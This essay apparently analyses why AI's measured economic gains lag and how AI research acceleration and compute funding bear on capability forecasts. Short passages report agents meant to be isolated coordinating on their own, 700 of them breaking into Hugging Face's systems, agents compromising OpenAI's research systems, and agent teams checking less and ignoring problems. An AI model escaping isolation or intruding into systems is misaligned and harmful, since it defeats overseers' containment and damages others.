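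The small effects so far have three main explanations. Hidden investment may make firms' true output higher than the published figures, slow reorganisation may be delaying real gains, or AI may not yet be useful enough for most of firms' work. All three can be true of different firms, but they lead to different predictions.

| | Hidden investment | Real delay | AI not yet useful enough |
|---|---|---|---|
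| Measured output of firms that adopt AI | Falls while staff build new processes, then rises | Changes little until the firm reorganises, and may fall during the disruption | Changes little, however well the firm reorganises |
| Market value | Rises as the firm builds assets that its books omit | Rises early if investors foresee the gains | Rises only if investors are too optimistic or expect better AI |
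| Spending on process change | Already large and growing | Small now, larger later | Small, with many abandoned trials |

The factories in McElheran and colleagues' study show a dip in productivity. Their lost routines and growing stocks of half-finished goods fit costly reorganisation better than pure mismeasurement. By contrast, about nine in ten executives see no effect on sales per employee, and the rest report gains more often than losses. Furman divides American firms into three groups, consistent with these findings. Some are less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how to use AI. Most have not yet used it on a large scale. Perhaps 10% have learned how to use it and are gaining substantially.

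A report of "no effect" can still hide redesign work that uses up the time AI saves.

Market values fit all three explanations, so they are little help in choosing between them. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study by Andrea Eisfeldt and co-authors, which found that firms whose staff did work highly exposed to AI gained 5% in value, relative to other firms, in the two weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Firms could not have built much hidden capital in two weeks, so investors must have been paying for expected future gains. Share prices can also change while firms' know-how stays the same, which is also a problem for the share-price method of measuring hidden capital. On 23 July 2026, the seven largest American technology companies lost about $800 billion of market value in one day, amid worries about their AI spending.

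Spending on process change would be the best test, but Soto and colleagues point out that these adjustment costs cannot be observed directly. By a rough calculation, hiding one percentage point of productivity growth a year would require firms to increase their uncounted work by about 1% of output every year. For someone who works 40 hours a week, that means 24 minutes a week on redesign and training in the first year, 48 in the second and 72 in the third. American employees spend about 108 minutes a week using AI for any purpose. Hidden investment on that scale is possible, but managers would probably notice if, by the third year, employees were spending two thirds as much time preparing for AI as using it.

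The evidence so far suggests that unmeasured investment is probably real but modest. Its strongest sign is the cloud payments that Bontadini and colleagues reclassified, and this correction affects the national total less than it affects which industries appear to use AI. Delay and limited usefulness together explain the rest better, because firms that use AI for under two hours a week per person have neither reorganised around it nor found it indispensable.

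Acemoglu wrote that, given the tasks current models are meant for, "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains", as Wells (2026) reports in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*. According to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Aghion and Bunel forecast far larger gains using the same formula with different assumptions about the inputs. As evidence that AI is useful, Soto and colleagues note that experiments consistently find it makes people more productive at particular tasks, but they add that this may do little for the firm if weak links elsewhere in its work hold it back.

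That suggests delay. Furman also argues that firms now use only a small part of what AI can do and would gain even if models stopped improving. The surveys cannot yet settle the question, because models were improving while firms were learning to use them. British executives increased their own weekly use from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year, perhaps because they had learned to use AI, because AI had become more useful, or both.

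The data also lag the technology. The executives answered before the release of newer models that can finish a week's work on some tasks, and the income share data end in 2024. If AI was not useful enough in 2025, the newer models should lead to a quick rise in use by the next survey. If the need to reorganise is holding firms back, better models will change the answers much less, and the firms that do best will be those that had already reorganised. Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether productivity grows faster in highly exposed industries than in others, though they warn that the trends may have differed before AI.

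## Whether AI can build organisational capital itself

The lag of 5 to 20 years is based on technologies that could not help firms adopt them. An electric motor could drive a lathe, but owners and engineers had to work out the new floor plan themselves, one factory at a time. AI can write software, turn old emails into written procedures, draft training material and pass work between departments. If it gets better at this every year, organisational capital will become cheaper to build, and firms may adapt much faster than they did to electricity. This is the best reply to the argument from history, because one can make it while accepting that firms have to reorganise.

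In the earlier example, where AI and organisational capital were each strictly required and organisational capital grew by 20% a year, useful AI input took 12.6 years to grow tenfold. If improving AI also helped firms reorganise, so that organisational capital grew by 20% in the first year and its growth rate rose by ten percentage points each year after that, the same tenfold growth would take 6.2 years.

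### The drop-in worker

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested in *Situational Awareness* that firms might skip most of the reorganisation. He expected a "drop-in remote worker" by about 2027, an AI that joins a company like a new employee, uses the same chat and software as its colleagues, and carries out projects alone. He thought fitting earlier models into a firm would take so much tedious work that many firms would not finish before it arrived. The drop-in worker would be far easier to use, so the economic value of AI might then jump.

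The agents of 2026 fit part of this description. They use ordinary software, and the best can finish some tasks that take a person a working week. But an insurer that put such agents into an unchanged claims department would avoid the cost of reorganising and give up most of the gain, as factory owners did when they replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts.

The comparison is limited because driving the machines made up less than a tenth of a factory's costs, while staff time makes up most of the cost of processing a claim. An AI that could do an adjuster's whole job might therefore pay for itself without any redesign, but if it could do only 80% of the job, somebody would have to decide who does the rest.

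### Firms that hired people to build with AI

In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) tested whether investment in AI creates organisational capital. Using 15 years of data on American public companies, they measured each firm's AI investment by the share of its employees with AI skills. They also used job descriptions to identify the jobs that build lasting, firm-specific knowledge into a company's systems and processes.

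Long (2026) reports in *Firms Investing More in AI Experienced Roughly One Additional Percentage Point* that firms whose share of AI staff grew one standard deviation faster had 6.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker between 2018 and 2024. Their total factor productivity grew by 7.5 points more. Both estimates amount to roughly one extra point a year. Acquisitions, offshoring, earlier productivity trends and the pandemic do not explain the gains. Babina and colleagues found no such gains in the decade before.

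About 58% of AI jobs build organisational capital, compared with 31% of other jobs, and the productivity gains are concentrated in the AI jobs that build it. Official accounts leave out most of what people in these jobs build, so some of the 7.5 points probably comes from the later, upward part of the J-curve.

The study is weaker evidence that AI builds organisational capital by itself. It counts people with AI skills, and some of them may be building that capital themselves. A data scientist who spends a year recording how adjusters price storm damage, for example, is doing the slow work that the optimists hope to avoid. Well-run firms may also have chosen to hire more of these people. In *Understanding Firms’ AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, Babina writes that the gains build up over several years, which fits a delay like the one with computers, and that they are especially strong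 at firms that began with little organisational capital.

That last finding fits the theory in *Organizational Learning Technologies* (Beraja and Talamàs, 2026) that AI speeds up learning inside firms by helping people write down tacit knowledge and by making better predictions. According to IESE (2026), the business school where Talamàs works, this could narrow the gap between new and mature firms and up to double American output in the long run. The output figure comes from a model and has no date.

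### Rewriting old software

Existing software can delay reorganisation, just as usable old factories delayed the switch to unit drive. An insurer with a payment system from the 1990s may keep its old approval rules because changing the code would cost too much. AI has made some of these code changes much cheaper.

Bun, a program for running JavaScript, consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, estimated that a small team would need a full year to rewrite it in another language and would have to stop fixing bugs in the meantime. Sumner did it in 11 days by supervising a large group of Claude agents.

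The work needed a lot of organisation. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner barred the agents from running slow commands and divided them into four groups of 16, each with its own copy of the code. Two other reviews looked for faults in each change. The agents translated the code in about two days, then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors that stopped it from running. Willison (2026) puts the cost at about $165,000 at list prices. Anthropic's coding tool has used the new version since June, and hardly anyone noticed the change.

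Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a model the company had not yet released, so few firms could have done the same at the time.

The project also replaced software that already worked, so Sumner could check the result with Bun's existing tests, which did not depend on the language Bun was written in. Those tests are organisational capital that people had built over years, and they made it possible to do the work in 11 days. An insurer with a well-tested payment system could probably replace it quickly now, but one that has only the habits of its staff would first have to write down what the system should do.

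### Who checks the extra work

Software teams may finish little more work when AI speeds up coding but the steps around it stay the same. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 companies up to March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests (sets of changes that someone reviews before they join the main program). The number of finished software tasks did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

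Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent more changes back for revision. Suppose a team spends ten hours on each change: six writing it, two reviewing it, and two deciding what to build and releasing it. If AI cuts the writing to two hours, the team can finish 67% more changes. If review time also doubles to four hours, it can finish only 25% more.

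Evidence from a single company is more encouraging. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software business told its developers to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of them from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer's pull requests rose from 21 a month to 44, so the company reached its target, but only in the tenth month.

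The announcement itself changed little. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and then kept rising with use. In He and colleagues' main estimate, AI raised developers' output by 46%, less than the doubling in the raw figures. Two stricter methods gave gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. Three new models came out during the study, and AI users did not measurably pull ahead of other developers after any of them. Few developers still worked without AI by then, so the comparison is imprecise, but it suggests that learning to use the tools mattered at least as much as getting better ones.

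The company's pull requests tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The share of changes developers later had to undo stayed flat.

This result is less discouraging than the paper's title suggests, because the company got past its bottleneck within months by letting AI do much of the checking. It is unclear whether the company lost anything by doing this. The number of changes later undone is a crude measure of quality, and developers also learn about each other's work through code review. If reviewers stop reading the code, the company may be running down organisational capital that it will need later, as the factories did when they dropped their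 regular production reviews.

Old code was an obstacle here too. AI raised output by 44% in parts of the codebase created since 2022, but by only 12% in older parts, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The newer parts also used more modern tools, so age may not be the only cause of the difference.

The evidence from software suggests that AI now greatly reduces the work of writing and rewriting things, but reduces the work of deciding what is right much less. Suppose an insurer's reorganisation takes three years to replace its software and clean up its records, then two years to agree who may settle which claims, test the new rules and retrain staff. If AI cut the first part to three months, the project would still take two and a quarter years. That is much shorter than history suggests, but better AI could shorten it much further only by speeding up the agreeing, testing and retraining.

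### Agents need organisation too

If agents could check each other reliably, people would be less of a constraint. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) tested teams of Claude agents on software and consulting tasks and found that they behaved less safely than a single agent of the same kind. One cause was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves problems to the others. Agents in teams checked less and ignored more problems, and letting them chat or criticise each other's work did not reliably help. Teams behaved as safely as a single agent when they had a designated safety lead or a shared document setting out their safety rules.

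Naming a person in charge and writing down the rules are among the oldest forms of organisational capital. Both are cheap, and a firm that has found a good arrangement for its agents can copy it at almost no cost. The study covers only Claude models, so the remedies may not work for other models.

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, built a model of how such teams could change the economy. Imas now works at Google DeepMind, as do the other two. They separate *competence*, which is skill at individual tasks, from *coordination*, which is how well agents work together. In their example, output depends on both:

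output per worker = L × e^(1.75 × m / (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

Here m is the number of workers in the firm, human or AI, L is the firm's competence and c is its average coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the loss from working with more colleagues. If c is below 1, output per worker peaks at m = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1 and then falls.

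| Coordination (c) | Best number of workers | Output per worker at that size, if L is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| Above 1 | No limit | No limit |

Doubling competence doubles every figure in the last column but doesn't change the best firm size. Raising coordination from 0.75 to 0.99 also nearly doubles output per worker, without making anyone better at any single task.

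AI crosses the competence threshold when it beats every person at every task, and the coordination threshold when c exceeds 1. Above the coordination threshold, a larger AI firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one, so in a large market one giant AI firm ends up with almost all the production. Imas and colleagues think AI might cross this threshold because copies of one model can pass on all their information about a task and have the same goal, whereas people have limited attention, know things they can't easily explain, and care about their own careers.

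In the model, an AI can also outperform every individual worker but not a firm. A worker who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of only 1.8, because the weaker skill holds the worker back. An AI that scores 3 at both has a competence of 3. But this worker and a colleague with the opposite scores reach 5 when they work together.

Today's AI seems well short of the coordination threshold. Imas and colleagues cite experiments in which output grew with team size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten times as many agents produced only three to five times as much. These estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner. They also report that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated set up their own message board, and 700 of them broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Agents can evidently coordinate without anyone's help, but firms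 need them to coordinate on the assigned work.

A forecast that extends benchmark scores tracks competence but not coordination, which most benchmarks do not measure. It could therefore be too early if competence rises for years without changing how firms work, or miss a sudden change if a small improvement in coordination crossed the threshold. Imas and colleagues stress that their model is not a forecast. Its firms also reorganise instantly and at no cost, so it can't be used to estimate how long real firms would take.

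### Firms built around AI from the start

A new firm has no old routines to replace, which is why electricity spread quickly among small Japanese workshops. The manufacturer MacroMed benefited from its new machines only at a new site with new staff. Imas and colleagues cite evidence that start-ups built around AI employ about 25% fewer people than others founded at the same time and have fewer layers of management. Their model predicts this while AI is competent but still poor at coordinating.

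Even new firms have to learn how to organise around AI. Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* describes a randomised trial of 515 start-ups in a three-month programme. Some received guidance on finding uses for AI across the business and reorganising around them. These firms found more uses, won more customers and earned nearly twice as much revenue as the rest, while needing less outside money. This supports the case for a short lag, because it suggests that a few months of good advice can replace years of trial and error. But young firms have little revenue, so doubling it is easier for them than for an established firm.

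Small firms can also use organisational capital that others have built. Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, studied a Chinese online marketplace that supplied the models and data and built generative AI into the software its sellers already used. Among sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan, those that adopted the AI sold 51.6% more a month than similar sellers that did not. The smallest sellers had the largest percentage gains, and the extra sales did not come mainly from rivals.

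Online sellers do similar work on one platform, so a shared system is unusually useful to them. Sharing a system would be harder for insurers, whose rules, contracts and records differ. A new insurer also needs a licence, financial reserves and a history of claims to set prices.

New firms take time to grow as well. If insurers built around AI began with 1% of the market and doubled their share every two years, they would have about a third of the market after ten years. The industry could change sooner, because established insurers might buy one of the newcomers or copy its methods once they started losing customers.

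## AI companies' own research and the revenue that pays for compute

AI companies get new models before anyone else and use them to develop the next ones. If that work is what improves AI, capability forecasts may not depend on how slowly insurers reorganise.

Whether unmeasured intangible capital matters for compute-based AI forecasts depends on two feedback loops. In the research loop, AI helps AI companies find better training methods, which produce better AI. In the revenue loop, customers pay for AI, and companies and their investors spend the money on chips and data centres, which also produce better AI. Most firms take part only in the revenue loop, so unless Narayanan is right that AI has to learn from real use, their slow adoption can delay capability only by reducing the money available for computing power.

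### Adoption inside AI companies

Davidson expects short lags in AI research and chip production because work that customers never see faces fewer regulations and less resistance from people who distrust AI. AI researchers also spend much of their time writing code, which AI does unusually well.

Events at OpenAI support this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that its median researcher, ranked by use, made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. That figure reached $2,400 in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Agents were then running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. Running time is weak evidence of the quality of the work, but it shows how quickly habits changed.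 By comparison, executives in other industries were using AI for about 1.5 hours a week.

In a November update, *The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

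OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so the improvement may not come entirely from better models. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of well-documented tasks and 10% of the rest. If researchers raise the well-documented share of what they delegate from 26% to 72%, the overall success rate doubles from 23% to 46% with no change in the AI. This example is extreme, because the models did improve over those months. But learning what to delegate is organisational capital, and OpenAI's staff seem to have built some of it within months. The lag of 5 to 20 years that history suggests for ordinary firms is therefore a poor guide to AI companies.

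### How much faster the research goes

The best evidence on results comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR reported that the pace had roughly doubled, to 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate applies to well-specified tasks.

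Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck to progress speeding up further over the next year. However, the assessment was not a controlled experiment, and the gains may not carry over to work with unclear goals.

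Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of progress takes a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. Effective compute grows through more computing power and better software. If progress doubles while computing power grows no faster than before, software has to supply all of the extra growth. Software that previously supplied half of the growth would have to improve three times as fast, and software that supplied two thirds would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
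2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so a pace two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, researchers would need a speed-up of perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with a factor of ten. The measurements of automation are harder to reconcile with that factor. If agents complete 46% of the work and people do the rest, the same amount of labour produces about 1.9 times as much, and a factor of ten would require agents to do 90%. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, where "led" means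 that it did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision.

These shares don't count experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time to run, or the help that agents give with the remaining work. OpenAI may also have automated less than Anthropic. Even so, the gap between two and ten is wide. Cotra may have given labour too little weight. If it counted for three quarters instead of half, making software progress 2.5 times as fast would take 3.4 times the labour, not 6.3. Some of the acceleration may also have causes other than AI. METR's estimate is more useful for forecasting capability, because it measures how fast the models improved and does not depend on how the work was divided.

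### The companies' own intangible capital

AI companies themselves own a lot of intangible capital, including training methods, the software and routines for running experiments, and proprietary data such as training environments (sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring). National accounts record more of this capital than of an insurer's redesigned claims process, because much of this capital counts as software or research.

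METR's report contains indirect evidence of how valuable this knowledge is. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said the aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If rivals could speed up by reading about Anthropic's work, then Anthropic's lead depends partly on know-how that they can't get directly by buying chips.

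Research infrastructure matters as well. In July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. Computing power used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, fell sharply, partly because teams were rearranging their workflows and partly because OpenAI had ordered a two-week pause.

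In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models to more secure systems. Within a week, the computing power devoted to them in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed had fallen by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Staff had to adapt to the new rules before they could use those chips for Astra again, but the company found other uses for most of them within days, far less time than an insurer would need to redirect a claims department.

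Some AI companies may also be better organised to use AI than others. According to the guesses in *My picture of the present in AI*, Anthropic is somewhat better adapted to it than OpenAI, and Google DeepMind probably makes worse use of it than either. The essay puts the speed-up at 1.6 for engineering but only about 1.15 for overall AI progress, which is well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. The gap between the engineering and overall figures illustrates how a gain in one activity can lead to a much smaller gain in the final result.

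OpenAI's uneven success rates with AI agents may reflect missing complementary investment. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The inference code may depend on knowledge that engineers have never written down, or lack tests that would let an agent check its work. If so, the company could raise the success rate by writing documentation and tests. The work may also simply be harder, in which case only a better model would help. The success rates alone don't show which explanation is right, but OpenAI could find out by giving the same model better documentation and tests and measuring the difference.

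Other evidence from OpenAI makes it less likely that missing context is the main obstacle. Agents are especially good at fixing problems in the company's internal research systems, which takes a lot of firm-specific knowledge. Several teams that used to hold sessions to help researchers with failed experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Agents can apparently find much of the context themselves, at least in a company where code and logs are already digital.

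Judgement seems a harder limit to overcome. OpenAI's researchers still complained about their agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas they were asked about behind the GPT-6 Astra model, but gave the company's coding agent some credit for key insights behind its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that agents' weakness at research without a defined goal is an unresolved bottleneck, though perhaps not one that developers must overcome for AI to automate AI research. It also notes that few people foresaw the importance of good training environments or of power supplies for data centres, so other bottlenecks may appear. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time, as weak links would. A company can remove some of these weak links by investing in its own processes, without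 having to wait for its customers.

### Where the money for compute comes from

Computing power is the one input to this research that AI companies can't produce through better organisation, and they pay for it partly with revenue from customers. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time of writing. Much of the recent increase comes from Anthropic, whose revenue has grown about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. Sales have evidently grown rapidly despite light use by the average firm, perhaps because a minority of customers buy a great deal.

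Spending has also grown quickly. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) added up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| Year | Capital spending of the five firms | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
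| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The totals include warehouses and other spending unrelated to AI, and some of the money goes abroad, so the percentages are approximate. American investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s.

Wachter and Wachter argue that the five firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in proportion to this spending. They use the investment to infer what the firms must believe. In their model, the AI sector's output depends on its capital and productivity, and firms want capital in proportion to productivity. They calculate that productivity would have to become about 2.7 times as high to justify the investment projected for 2027. That alone would add about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, and further jumps of the same size could bring the addition to 58 points.

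The 2.7 figure is inferred from the firms' spending on the assumption that they are investing sensibly, so it is not evidence that they are right. The model also assumes that wages and financing adjust without friction, and its output equation omits whether customers are ready to use AI. If customers reorganise slowly, the firms may be right about the technology and still run short of money because they have to pay their bills before the revenue arrives.

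Delay is especially costly with chips because they lose value quickly. At 30% a year, the rate in GATE, they lose 51% of their value in two years. If customers need two more years than expected before they can use a new data centre, its owner recovers only about half of what it had counted on. An owner of electrical cables in the 1920s could wait much longer because cables lost value more slowly.

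Davidson's model has no such risk. Once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" to its potential, and worldwide spending on AI chips doubles about every three years. Davidson mentions that the money might come from product revenue or from investors attracted by impressive demonstrations, but does not model either in detail. Investors in the model respond to what AI could do, regardless of what firms have bought, so slow adoption can't reduce spending. The economy affects spending on chips only through GDP growth. Five years before full automation, output in the model grows by about 8% a year, five points more than usual, which adds about five points to spending growth of around 22%.

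### How long investors can fill the gap

For a time, an AI company can pay for computing power with money from investors who expect later returns, instead of with revenue. In an invented example, a company spends $40 billion on computing power in the first year and 2.2 times as much each year after that. It spends all its revenue on this, and investors cover the rest. The table shows the amounts in billions of dollars if revenue triples every year and if it grows by only 50% a year.

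| Year | Spending on compute | Revenue, fast adoption | Needed from investors | Revenue, slow adoption | Needed from investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 88 | 60 | 28 | 30 | 58 |
| 3 | 194 | 180 | 14 | 45 | 149 |
| 4 | 426 | 540 | 0 | 68 | 358 |

Under slow adoption, the company needs an extra $30 billion in the second year, which optimistic investors may readily provide. By the fourth year it needs more than five times its revenue. If investors refuse, it can spend only $68 billion, less than it spent in the second year. A forecaster who extended the spending trend would see no sign of slow adoption for three years and would then greatly overestimate spending in the fourth.

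Real companies can hold out longer than this one, because most of the five large firms have profitable businesses outside AI and many of their commitments run for years. Microsoft's leases that had not yet begun, for instance, rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026, with starting dates up to 2031. A loss of confidence would reduce the supply of computing power only gradually. But some of the large firms' expected revenue comes from AI companies. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate for Amazon partly on very large orders for computing power from OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on their own customers and investors. If ordinary firms spent less on AI than expected, the shortfall would spread from the AI companies to the owners of the data centres.

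Epoch AI expects investors to be more cautious than the planner in GATE, paying for each step only after they see what the products of the previous one earn. Each step also takes longer than the last. A company can rent a modest number of chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about half a year, but a large data centre takes one to three years and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying its results. OpenAI had more than $15 billion of computing equipment in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that pace a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it until around 2035.

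Slow adoption lengthens each step, because investors can't judge the returns until customers have reorganised. If a tenfold expansion takes two years to build and investors need another year to judge the returns, two successive expansions take six years. They take ten years if customers need three years to show results.

Epoch AI acknowledges that investors may not wait for sales if other measures come to predict them well enough, and that builders can move faster. xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days. AI companies could also increase their training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by devoting a larger share of their existing chips to it. Investment has so far grown faster than a cautious approach would suggest, and the five firms' spending is set to double in 2026. Wachter and Wachter's estimate for 2027 implies slower growth of 44%, which may be an early sign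 of the limits Epoch AI describes. The firms have not published forecasts for that year.

Fast adoption could also reduce returns, for a different reason. In the Bank for International Settlements working paper *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues that large-scale automation would raise the share of output that goes to investment, and that the shrinking consumer market might leave AI innovation without enough returns.

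Suppose an economy produces 100, invests 25 and consumes 75. Automation raises output to 120 but also raises the invested share to 40%, so consumption falls to 72 and companies that sell to consumers have a smaller market. AI companies could still sell to the firms that are investing, but those firms invest because they expect to have customers eventually. If consumption falls in this way, faster reorganisation would not by itself give AI companies enough revenue to pay for the next generation of computing power.

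### What a funding shortfall would do to capability dates

The size of the delay depends on how well research can continue with less money. Suppose AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute, which is Davidson's best guess for the FLOP gap, and FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half years. In the first row below, software efficiency triples every year, as it has in recent years, and spending on training runs grows at the rate Epoch AI reported for OpenAI's computing equipment.

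| Spending on the largest training run | Software efficiency | Years to gain a factor of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.2-fold a year | Triples each year | 4.3 |
| Stays the same | Triples each year | 6.7 |
| Stays the same | Doubles each year, because researchers run fewer experiments | 9.5 |
| Grows 2.2-fold a year | Grows ninefold a year, with help from AI | 2.8 |
| Stays the same | Grows ninefold a year, with help from AI | 3.7 |

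Without help from AI, a freeze in spending delays the result by more than two years, or by about five if research also slows. But if AI doubles the pace of software progress, a company with frozen spending still reaches the result sooner than in the first row. Cotra's reading of METR's figures implies an even faster pace. This speedup is the best reason to think that slow adoption will hardly delay capability, since a strong research loop could make up for a weak revenue loop.

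The weak point is the assumption that AI can double the pace of software progress without more computing power. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish, and experiments matter as much as labour in Cotra's calculation. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have to find ever more ideas for each experiment. The 2026 measurements can't show whether researchers would manage this, because the data come from companies whose computing power was growing quickly. If spending grows more slowly in 2027, that will be a first test of how much research can speed up with less support from revenue.
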